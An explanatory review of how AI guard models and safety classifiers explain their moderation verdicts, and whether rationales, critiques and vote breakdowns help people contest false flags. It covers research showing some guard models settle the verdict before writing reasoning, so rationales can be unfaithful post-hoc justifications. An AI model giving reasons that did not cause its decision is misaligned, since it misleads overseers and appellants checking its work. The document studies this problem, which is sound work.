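# Explanations for automated safety judgements: whether rationales, critiques and vote breakdowns help people contest them

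## What an explanation of a safety judgement is meant to do

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether content breaks a safety rule. Social media platforms run these models on posts, and companies that offer chatbots run them on users' requests and the chatbot's answers. A classifier built from a language model is called a guard model, and it usually checks what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. Older classifiers return a label or a number. Some newer systems also give an explanation, which may be the rule that applies, a sentence or two of reasoning, a transcript of several models arguing, or a count of the models' votes. These explanations might help people spot a wrong decision and get it overturned, but they might also make a wrong decision more convincing than a bare label would.

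### From a post to a verdict

The simplest guard models produce only numbers. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the company Reflection that takes a user's request, with or without the chatbot's answer, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in the company's policy. The system flags an item if any score reaches a threshold, set by default to 0.5. The model learned the categories in training, from about 167,000 records that other models had labelled or scored, and is not given the policy itself.

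OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with that reasoning. Operators can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Reasoning takes time and computing power, so for some kinds of risk OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and uses reasoning only on the content they flag.

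Both designs can mark safe content as unsafe (a false flag) or let unsafe content through (a missed harm). *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, reports the false positive rate, which is the share of safe content that a model flags, and the false negative rate, which is the share of unsafe content that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe items, their own model still caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model that had nearly matched it at default settings, caught 46.6%. In this comparison, models that reason in words were harder to tune than one that produces only scores, because the scores extracted from a reasoning model's verdict cluster near 0 and 1 and leave an operator little to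 adjust.

When harmful content is rare, a 5% limit on wrongly flagging acceptable posts still allows far more wrong flags than correct ones. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, 100,000 posts would include 290 hateful ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag almost 5,000 acceptable posts, about seventeen for every hateful one, even if it caught all 290. On the real tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which a classifier caught most of the hateful posts and flagged few others. The scores did rank posts well enough to decide which ones human reviewers should read first.

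A flag is wrong if the policy, as careful readers apply it, does not cover the flagged content, but careful readers do not always agree. The jury of language models that labelled part of the Iris training data agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

### One post in seven formats

Suppose someone posts: *A man on my bus shouted "immigrants are vermin" at my mother. Nobody should have to hear that on the way to work.* The platform's rule H2 forbids comparing a protected group to animals but allows quoting such a comparison to condemn it. The classifier flags the post anyway.

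Earlier models made this mistake too. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that GPT-4 classed 8.9% of replies written to counter hateful claims as hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports much higher error rates for three open models on HateCheck, a suite of short test posts. They misclassified between 77% and 94% of the posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Current models do far better, though not all of them do well. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four on HateCheck, and each scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts. One of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 posts that quote hate speech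 to challenge it. Its written reasons identified the words as a quotation but still counted them against the post.

Here is the bus post with its verdict in each of the formats that platforms or researchers have tried. The wording is invented.

| Format | What the reader sees beside the post |
|---|---|
| Bare label | Unsafe. |
| Cited rule | Unsafe under rule H2. |
| Highlighted words | Unsafe, with "immigrants are vermin" marked in colour. |
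| Rationale | Unsafe. The post compares a protected group to vermin, which rule H2 forbids. |
| Critique | The verdict treats the insult as the author's own. The author attributes it to a stranger and condemns it in the next sentence. |
| For-and-against arguments | Removing the post spares readers a degrading phrase but silences someone who objects to it. Keeping it leaves the objection in public but repeats the phrase. |
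| Vote breakdown | Unsafe, 4 to 1. |

A rationale is a model's written reason for its own decision, while a critique is a model's argument about another model's decision or reasoning. For-and-against arguments give reasons on both sides of each option without recommending either side. A vote breakdown comes from a panel of several models, or several differently prompted copies of one model, that judge the same item.

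The bare label tells the post's author only the outcome. The rule number is more useful than it looks, because it lets the author look up H2 and find the exemption for quotations. The highlighting correctly marks the words that set off the flag, but it is nearly useless because the case for the post rests on the words around them. (*TRACE* scores guard models on the evidence they mark as well as on the verdict, so researchers do treat the marking as something that can be wrong.) The rationale gives the author a statement to check against the post, and the statement is wrong, since the man on the bus made the comparison. Whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that it states what actually led the model to its decision, is a separate question.

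The critique makes the case against the decision on the author's behalf, but a model can write an equally fluent critique of a correct decision. The for-and-against format leaves the reader to weigh the arguments. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related format in which one model prosecutes, another defends and a third gives the ruling. A vote of 4 to 1 shows that there was disagreement, but not what it was about.

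Existing systems differ widely in how much of this they expose. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited several on slurs that a community has reclaimed. WildGuard classifies a text as harmful or not without naming a category, while Llama Guard 3 names the category. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category, but users cannot see the score at which a platform acts. ShieldGemma applies a published policy but gives no reasons. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), operators can choose whether the model returns a single digit, a rule number, or a verdict with a confidence level and a short rationale.

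### Who reads it

Someone whose post the classifier flagged often does not know the rule, but does know things that no one else in the process knows, including what the post was about, who said the words in it, and what they meant by repeating them. An explanation helps if it connects the rule to the post closely enough for the author to see which of these facts would matter.

People who report or review content are in nearly the opposite position. Professional reviewers know the rules but lack the context. Kath and colleagues see language models as an aid that summarises evidence and drafts reasons for these reviewers, who face large volumes of flagged items under complicated, changing policies. Drafted reasons save reviewers reading time, but some of that reading was how they checked the classifier. Ordinary users who report a post may have the time to check it but seldom have the training.

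The operator who tunes the system cares less about the bus post than about the next thousand posts like it. One rationale that overlooks a quotation could be a slip, but fifty suggest a fault in the policy text or the model. OpenAI presents the reasoning partly as something developers can read in order to revise the policy. But when Chance and Chang added explicit definitions to the prompts, the models' justifications filled with the definitions' vocabulary, while the decisions improved for some models and got worse for others. An operator who read only the new rationales could easily conclude that the change had worked.

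### The steps of contesting a decision

Contesting a decision means giving reasons against it to someone or something that can change it. To get the bus post restored, its author has to notice that the decision is an error, find grounds to object, reach a reviewer, and get the decision reversed.

This author can easily notice an error because they know what the post meant. A reviewer will find it harder, and a stated confidence level may not help, since 84% of the errors that Wang and Song recorded for MiniMax came with a confidence of 0.9 or more. A missed harm may go unnoticed because no one receives a message when a classifier lets something through. Somebody has to come across the content and report it.

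Explanations should help most with finding a ground. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that people need explanations to put forward solid arguments, and that explanations without an option to contest may do little to give them a voice. They also separate appeals against single outcomes from debate over the choices made in building the system. If rule H2 had no exemption for quotations, the classifier would have applied it correctly, and the author's quarrel would be with the people who wrote the rule. The author would need an argument about why the platform chose that rule, which even a good rationale for the verdict would not supply. Yurrita and colleagues want systems to explain such choices too.

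Reaching a reviewer and getting a reversal depend more on procedure than on the wording of the explanation, even where the law obliges platforms to give reasons. Other kinds of help are easily mistaken for a reversal. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes contestability from recourse and negotiability. Recourse means correcting faulty data or learning what to do differently next time, and negotiability means being able to work flexibly around formal criteria. A notice that invites the author to delete an insult and post again offers recourse, but the original decision stands. These distinctions apply readily enough to moderation, but the 60 people in the paper's workshops, held in four countries, discussed medical diagnosis, hiring, credit and policing, so their opinions are weaker evidence about posts.

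### Trust, reliance and recovery

What people do with an AI's advice is a better test of whether an explanation helped than whether they say they trust the system more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the AI's advice. Overreliance is accepting the AI's decision when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The recovery rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person corrects.

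An invented example shows why accuracy cannot replace these measures. An AI makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 right. A reader reviews all 100 without explanations, then reviews a new but equivalent set with explanations in a separate trial. Because each decision is yes or no, rejecting a wrong one gives the correct answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, of 80 | 60 | 72 |
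| Wrong decisions accepted, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong decisions corrected, of 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct final answers, of 100 | 72 | 78 |

Accuracy rises by six points, so a company could truthfully report that explanations improved its reviewers' decisions, even though the recovery rate fell from 60% to 30%. The reader has only become more likely to agree with the AI, which raises accuracy because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong. Someone who accepted every judgement without reading it would score 80, higher than in either trial, but would correct none of the AI's mistakes.

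The gain depends on that mix of cases. Suppose the same reader reviews 100 right decisions and 100 wrong ones, as might happen in an appeals queue where people mostly challenge real mistakes. Without explanations, the reader correctly judges 75 of the right decisions and 60 of the wrong ones, or 135 of 200. With explanations, those figures are 90 and 30, or 120 of 200. At these acceptance rates, explanations raise accuracy only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. They could therefore improve accuracy across all of a platform's decisions but reduce it in appeals, where errors get corrected.

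Experiments have found that explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI's wrong predictions or help people correct them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered law-school admission questions, and explanations from a language model raised their agreement with correct predictions from 62.5% to 89.2% and their recovery from incorrect ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. A study that reports only the joint accuracy of person and AI could not distinguish these two patterns. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates that approach from measuring reliance on good and bad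 advice separately.

A reader who accepts an AI's wrong judgement has not been misled by it if they already held the same view. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people to decide first, then showed them the advice and let them revise. The person who wrote a flagged post always has a prior opinion, but a reviewer who sees the post, the verdict and the rationale all at once may never have formed one.

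## Guard models that write rationales

Some guard models write a rationale after reaching a verdict. Others write it first, but it seems to make little difference to the verdict. In one recent design, a separate component writes the rationale only when somebody asks for it. A reviewer who sees a verdict and a rationale beside a flagged post will probably assume that the reasoning produced the verdict. What the post's author can achieve by rebutting the rationale depends on which kind of model wrote it.

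### How a guard model learns to give reasons

Most datasets of harmful content have labels but no explanations, so researchers who want to train a model to explain its verdicts need another source. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used larger models. They started with BeaverTails, a set of prompts and chatbot responses that people had sorted into categories of harm. They gave each exchange and its correct label to GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which wrote explanations of why the label was right. They then trained a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, on 15,000 exchanges with both the labels and the explanations. They call the explanations critiques, but the trained model produces rationales, since it writes about its own verdicts.

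Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right output a low probability. ThinkGuard's loss has two parts:

L = L_cls + L_critique

L_cls = −Σ log P(label | prompt, response)

L_critique = −Σ log P(next token | tokens so far, prompt, response, label)

A token is a word or a piece of one. The first part penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises explanations that differ from the larger model's. In the second formula, the label is to the right of the bar, which means the model already has it when it starts to explain. The finished model also gives the label first, then any categories of harm, then the explanation. The explanation therefore cannot have influenced the label, although training on explanations may have changed how the model judges in general. An operator can save time by stopping the model after the label.

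Wen and colleagues also compared the two orders on BeaverTails. The model that explained first reached 78.1% accuracy, and the model that gave its label first reached 81.2%. The more accurate model writes its explanation after its label, so the explanation cannot be the cause of the label.

In one sample output, the DeepSeek model explains a verdict that was already settled. A user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and the chatbot suggests an emergency exit. The assessment given to the model labels the exchange as violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. Aiding is easy to explain, but the model's rationale for violence is that fare dodgers might resist if someone catches them.

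Training on explanations helped a little. Guard models are usually scored by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe items caught, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Across four benchmarks, the original Llama Guard 3 averaged 64.4, a version trained on the new labels alone averaged 72.3, and ThinkGuard, which was also trained on explanations, averaged 74.8. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without explanations, and the label-only version was slightly ahead on two of the four benchmarks. Wen and colleagues expect the explanations to make decisions easier to interpret and trust, but they scored only the verdicts and listed the explanations in a table of features.

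### Whether reasoning improves the verdicts

GuardReasoner, a family of guard models also from 2025, generates its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning could at least affect the verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes GuardReasoner's training data as 127,465 examples, each with a reasoning trace and three verdicts: whether the request is harmful, whether the chatbot complied, and whether the response is harmful. The models first learn to imitate the traces, then learn in a second round of training to prefer traces that end in the correct verdict.

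In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested whether reasoning first improves accuracy. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same data, once with labels alone and once with reasoning before the label. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning after being given the correct labels. Some of its traces mentioned the label they were supposed to arrive at, so the researchers filtered those out. The reasoning model scored about one point higher on standard safety benchmarks and about three points higher on custom policies. Nearly all of the gain on custom policies came from tests in which local rules override the usual ones, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal setting. On those tests, the label-only model scored 81.8 and the reasoning model scored 88.2.

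Na ran the same kind of comparison on GuardReasoner's data with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and found no gain. The released GuardReasoner of that size, trained with the full recipe, scored 0.63 points higher than Na's label-only version. Na then trained LeanGuard, a model a third as large that reads the text once and returns labels without generating any text. It scored 82.90, compared with 82.05 for the released GuardReasoner, and used roughly a hundredth of the computation.

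| Comparison | Base model and test | F1 with reasons | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, 8B; four benchmarks, reasons after the label | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B; standard benchmarks | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B; custom policies | 87.8 | 84.5 |
| Na | Llama 3.2, 1B; three moderation tasks | 81.35 | 81.42 |
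| Na | T5-base, 220M; three moderation tasks | 72.97 | 80.02 |

(Na treats the large drop for T5, an older design, as side evidence, because it may reflect that model's trouble with generating a verdict after a long text.)

The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. On standard benchmarks, where the categories of harm are familiar, reasoning before answering raised the Llama models' scores by at most a point. Na expects reasoning to help with policies that combine several rules or need several steps, and the custom-policy scores fit this. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a model that can switch its reasoning on and off. It scored 84.6 with reasoning and 84.7 without on standard benchmarks, and 86.8 with reasoning and 85.5 without on custom policies. So a model may keep some of what it learns from explanations in training even when it writes none. H2, with its exemption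 for quotations, is probably closer to the custom policies than to the standard benchmarks. However, all of these models are small and Na did not test general-purpose reasoning models, so the null result may not hold for a system like gpt-oss-safeguard.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard model that argues both sides before it labels a user's request. ARBITER first writes a safe hypothesis, the strongest innocent reading of the request, and an unsafe hypothesis, the strongest harmful one. It then compares the two in a short deliberation, names a winner and returns a label. If the label is unsafe, it also returns the exact phrases that make the request unsafe. Applied to the bus post, this format would at least force the model to write down the reading that the post's author would raise on appeal.

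GPT-4o wrote GuardReasoner's training traces, whereas ARBITER's own base model writes both hypotheses and the deliberation for its training text, without seeing the correct label. This reduces the pressure to justify a known answer but doesn't remove it, because the training text always names the correct hypothesis as the winner after each deliberation, even if the deliberation favoured the other side.

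With an ordinary loss, reasoning made models worse at identifying unsafe requests. Islam and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on all three, and the model without reasoning did best in eight of the nine combinations. They attribute this to the ordinary loss summing over tokens, which lets long reasoning outweigh the label. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and each of 100 tokens of reasoning a probability of 0.5, the label adds about 0.1 to the loss and the reasoning about 69. ARBITER's loss averages over each part of the output separately and gives the reasoning a tenth of the label's weight. With this loss, ARBITER beat the model without reasoning in eight of the nine combinations. But the paper doesn't test the new loss on a model without reasoning, so the loss may account for most of the improvement.

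### Testing whether a rationale is faithful

Accuracy can't show whether a rationale is faithful to what led to the verdict, because a model that is just as accurate without reasoning can still depend on its reasoning when it writes it. Na tested faithfulness more directly in two ways. In the first test, the guard model wrote its reasoning several times for the same input, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. In the second, Na used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict the verdict at different points in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the model reaches its verdict before it writes the reasoning, which then justifies that verdict.

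The probe is stronger evidence that the reasoning didn't affect the verdict than the stable verdicts are. A model could reach the same verdict every time and still need the reasoning to get there, just as someone who adds up a column of figures five times gets the same total but has to do the sum each time. The probe shows only that information about the verdict is present early on, and the model might still need the reasoning to act on it. A better test would be to alter the reasoning midway and see whether the verdict changes to match.

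Comparing the rationale with the verdict is easier, and Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, turned that comparison into two scores. A second language model acts as judge:

S_pg = J_pg(C, X, R)

S_de = J_de(R, Y)

S_pec = λ·S_pg + (1 − λ)·S_de

Here C is the policy, X the content, R the rationale and Y the verdict. Policy grounding, S_pg, measures whether the rationale applies the policy correctly to the content. Decision entailment, S_de, measures whether the verdict follows from the rationale. The judge scores from 1 to 10 and gives no more than 3 to a rationale that points to the opposite verdict. The weight λ sets how much each score counts towards the total.

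The rationale for the bus post would score high on decision entailment, because the verdict follows from it, but should score low on policy grounding, because it leaves out H2's exemption. If the model had written that the author quotes the insult to condemn it, but still labelled the post unsafe, Wang and colleagues would call this over-enforcement. Under-enforcement is the reverse, where the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is safe. An over-enforced verdict should be the easiest kind to contest, since the author need only quote the platform's explanation.

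Wang and colleagues used the scores to discard poor rationales from the training data. They also looked for the internal components most involved in writing the rationale and in choosing the verdict, and trained the model to keep the two groups working together as they do in consistent examples. The combined score of their 7-billion-parameter model rose from 8.02 to 9.39 on users' requests. Another table in the paper gives the starting score as 8.39, so differences of a few tenths should be treated with caution. Low scores were associated with less accurate verdicts, so they could help in deciding what a human should check. But a model can also learn consistency separately from accuracy. A rival training method scored higher on consistency than ConsisGuard, 9.65 against 9.36, but its verdicts were slightly less accurate. Neither score shows whether the rationale caused the verdict, because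 a model that decides first and then writes a fitting justification would do well on both.

Deleting the evidence gets closer to causes. Islam and colleagues took requests that ARBITER had correctly flagged, removed the phrases it had cited, and ran it again. The measure is the average fall in the probability of an unsafe verdict:

Comp = (1/N) Σ (p_before − p_after)

Before deletion, the model gave "unsafe" an average probability of 0.99. Removing all the cited phrases lowered this by between 0.44 and 0.81, depending on the training and test data, so the phrases mattered. Where the drop was smallest, the average probability was still 0.56. Islam and colleagues did not report the effect of deleting other phrases of similar length, which would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the sentence.

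The bigger gap for contesting decisions is that the test covered only correct flags. The experiment doesn't show whether the cited phrases explain ARBITER's false flags, which are the ones people have reason to appeal. Even if a false flag's citation passed the test, the flag would still be wrong. If a model cited "immigrants are vermin" in the bus post, deleting those words would surely lower the score, so the citation would be faithful, but it would be as little use on appeal as highlighting the same words.

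Citing the right evidence is a separate skill from reaching the right verdict, and guard models not trained for it seem to be poor at it. On *TRACE*, the model that cited evidence best had verdict F1 scores of 84 to 88, but the overlap between the words it cited and the words annotators had marked scored only 12 to 15 out of 100.

ARBITER's written deliberation is less reliable than its wording may suggest. Two annotators read 200 of its outputs and found that the deliberation agreed with the final label in about 85% of them. In the rest, the comparison of the two hypotheses did not support the label.

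LR-Guard generates written reasons only when someone asks for them. It replaces ARBITER's two hypotheses and deliberation with 32 placeholder tokens, which the model processes in a single pass before it decides (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). On single requests, LR-Guard took about half a second to return its label and phrases, while ARBITER took almost ten seconds. A second set of trained weights generates the reasons from the model's internal states after the verdict, so the text doesn't affect the verdict.

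The internal states affect the verdict. When Islam and colleagues replaced them with the states from a request with the opposite label, LR-Guard generally became less confident of the right answer. The link between those states and the text is much weaker. The component that writes the text was trained to reproduce what ARBITER had written about the same request, so someone who asks LR-Guard for its reasons gets an estimate of what ARBITER would have said. The component also has access to the request itself, so it could produce a plausible account without using the states much. One annotator compared 100 reconstructions with ARBITER's originals. All three parts kept their meaning in 72 cases, and the conclusion matched LR-Guard's own verdict in 85.

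### Rebutting a reason that did not cause the verdict

Suppose the classifier flags any post that puts a protected group next to an animal, regardless of who is speaking. Its rationale for flagging the bus post is that the author compared immigrants to vermin. The author appeals and points to the quotation marks. If a person reviews the appeal with H2 at hand, the post should be restored, and it hardly matters that the rationale described the model's decision poorly. But if the platform sends the post back to the same model, the author has rebutted a sentence that did not produce the verdict. The model may flag the post again and give another reason, perhaps that the post repeats degrading language without enough context.

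Winning the appeal does not remove the cause of the flag. The author follows the rationale and makes clear who is speaking in the next post, but is flagged again. If the model is reacting to a pair of words, an operator who reads such rationales and spells out H2's exemption more fully will not prevent these flags either.

Yet a reason can be useful even if it played no part in the verdict. Na grants that an operator can audit a written trace whether or not it changed anything, and the post's author can use it too. Someone appealing a parking fine doesn't need to know what the warden was thinking. The ticket names an offence and a place, and if the car was somewhere else, the fine should be cancelled. A published rationale could bind a platform in the same way. If the platform says it removed a post for comparing a protected group to vermin, the author should only have to show that the man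 on the bus made the comparison. Other authors could hold the platform to the same reading of its rule.

For this to work, the platform has to adopt the rationale as its own reason, and whoever hears the appeal has to reverse the decision if that reason fails. The platform also has to commit to its reason when it takes the post down, because a guard model can produce a new rationale in seconds, whereas a parking authority cannot easily invent a new offence for every ticket it loses. This is an argument against writing reasons only on request, as LR-Guard does and as Na suggests for models that return only labels. Writing them on request saves computing, but it leaves no stated reason at the time of removal, so an operator could later generate several and publish the one that is easiest to defend.

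A vague reason doesn't commit anyone to anything, because it contains no claim that can be disproved. ConsisGuard's judge scores whether the rationale connects a particular rule to the post and whether the verdict follows from the rationale. In an appeal of this kind, these properties matter more than faithfulness. But an operator who wants to prevent the next false flag still has to find out what caused this one.

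## Experiments in which people read an AI's rationale

People who read an AI's reasons usually accept more of its right answers. Studies conflict on whether they also accept more of its wrong answers, and this seems to depend largely on whether readers had something to check the reasons against. Most participants answered factual questions, solved logic problems or made predictions, and only three of the studies below used harmful content.

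### More agreement with right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why Theta's answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so the explanations for its wrong answers were as fluent as those for its right ones.

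| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer was often the one people already found plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, while the recovery rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

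Explanations also left people with fewer questions. When Theta's wrong answer came without an explanation, participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask in 65.3% of cases, compared with 27.6% when it came with one. This may matter more for contesting decisions than the change in agreement, since someone who is satisfied with an answer is unlikely to challenge it.

Sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Some of that gap may reflect differences between people who check links and people who don't. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which a working system can't guarantee.

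Showing people an explanation as well as the sources raised their acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. At those rates, the explanation improves accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then put the country's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. This difference is less certain than the others in the experiment because the researchers didn't plant the contradictions, and the three questions where they appeared may have differed from the rest in other ways.

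*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports that explanations made people rely more on the AI but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether the person earned more than a threshold or whether the person, a student, would pass a class. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Reliance rose most clearly with the neutral explanations. The extremely persuasive ones had less effect on reliance and slowed people down, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the rise came from people relying on wrong predictions, even though they learned after every case whether their choice had been correct.

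Readers probably couldn't have used these explanations to catch an error. For example, an explanation might be that a student will pass because they study five to ten hours a week and have never failed a class. Readers can confirm both facts in the table, but they can't tell from it whether those facts are enough to predict a pass, so a prediction can be wrong even when every fact in its explanation is true.

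### When explanations helped people catch errors

The law-school-test experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had the opposite result for wrong answers. People who read a language model's explanations agreed with more of the right predictions and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the prediction. The participants were 80 science and engineering students, 20 in each of four groups, and the researchers paid them for each correct answer. Each participant answered ten questions, of which ChatGPT-5 had got six right and four wrong.

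People who saw the model's explanations answered 72.5% of questions correctly and were the only group to score higher than the model, which scored 60%. People who saw only the prediction scored 48.5%. Those who also saw explanations written by human experts scored 55.5%, and those who also saw the model's stated probability for each option scored 47.0%.

These questions test whether a conclusion follows from a short argument, so readers have all the text they need to check the model's explanation. The researchers also asked the model to write a sentence or two on each of the four options, describing its content and how it related to the argument. Participants could therefore read about the right option even when the model chose a wrong one. A guard model usually justifies only its own verdict, so its rationale may help less.

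The experiment was also small. Each group made 80 judgements on wrong predictions, all about the same four questions. Recovery improved from 22 of those 80 judgements to 38.

The same researchers also tried visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel from a grid of shapes. The group that saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of right predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones, compared with 37.5% for the group that saw probabilities. The differences between the formats weren't statistically significant, and the formats used different models and partly different puzzles, so the results are weak evidence that one format works better than another.

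A separate experiment with 27 students shows more clearly what the explanation added. The students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly moved after the prediction but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. The researchers suggest that the explanation may not have improved accuracy because people find it hard to translate words back into shapes, whereas the law-school questions are already in words.

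### Evidence without the argument

If checking protects readers, it might be better to give them the AI's sources without its argument. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants eight claims with an AI's verdict on each. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents that the AI had used with one click, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

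| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

None of these differences between explanations was statistically significant. People used far fewer wrong verdicts than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks aren't equivalent. Choosing more research is easier than giving the opposite answer, because the person doesn't have to decide that the AI is wrong. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

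The study does show that explanations can lead people to check less. Among people given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those given an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those given an explanation of uncertainty. Some participants compared the explanations with the documents and spotted errors in the AI's logic. Others may have treated the explanation as a summary that saved them the reading.

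In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied the evidence and the argument separately. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had people check the accuracy of sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot with help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI scored 60.5%, while a majority vote of the human raters scored 71.3%. The researchers therefore kept the AI's rating where it was confident and had people rate the rest.

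On those difficult sentences, search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation, label and confidence led to overreliance. The full system reached 91.3% accuracy when people saw only the evidence and 89.3% when they worked unaided. This is the strongest case here for withholding the rationale, but the advantage didn't last. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the leading forms of assistance became harmful. Professional moderators do the same work for months, so a result from their first afternoon with a tool may be a poor guide to their later decisions.

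Evidence can also be incomplete, and in an earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people were less accurate when the system had failed to retrieve the relevant passages. An argument may be useful if it directs people to the evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%, while the AI's confidence poorly predicted whether people switched.

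### Choosing which reasons to show

Another approach is to keep the explanations but choose them case by case. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from a simple statistical model. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might have contributed to the recommendation. In the first experiment, with 134 people predicting incomes and 150 predicting reoffending, these analyses made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, whether people saw them all at once or one by one in random order.

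The researchers then built an algorithm to select them. For each case it predicts what the person would decide unaided and combines that with the model's recommendation to get a target decision, which tends to be more accurate than either. It then scores each available analysis r by how much it should move the person towards the target:

U(r) = log [P(target decision after reading r) / P(target decision before reading r)]

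A positive score means the analysis makes the target decision more likely. The algorithm also accounts for what it could show next, and stops when further analyses would not help. It learned how people respond from participants in the first experiment who read the analyses in random order.

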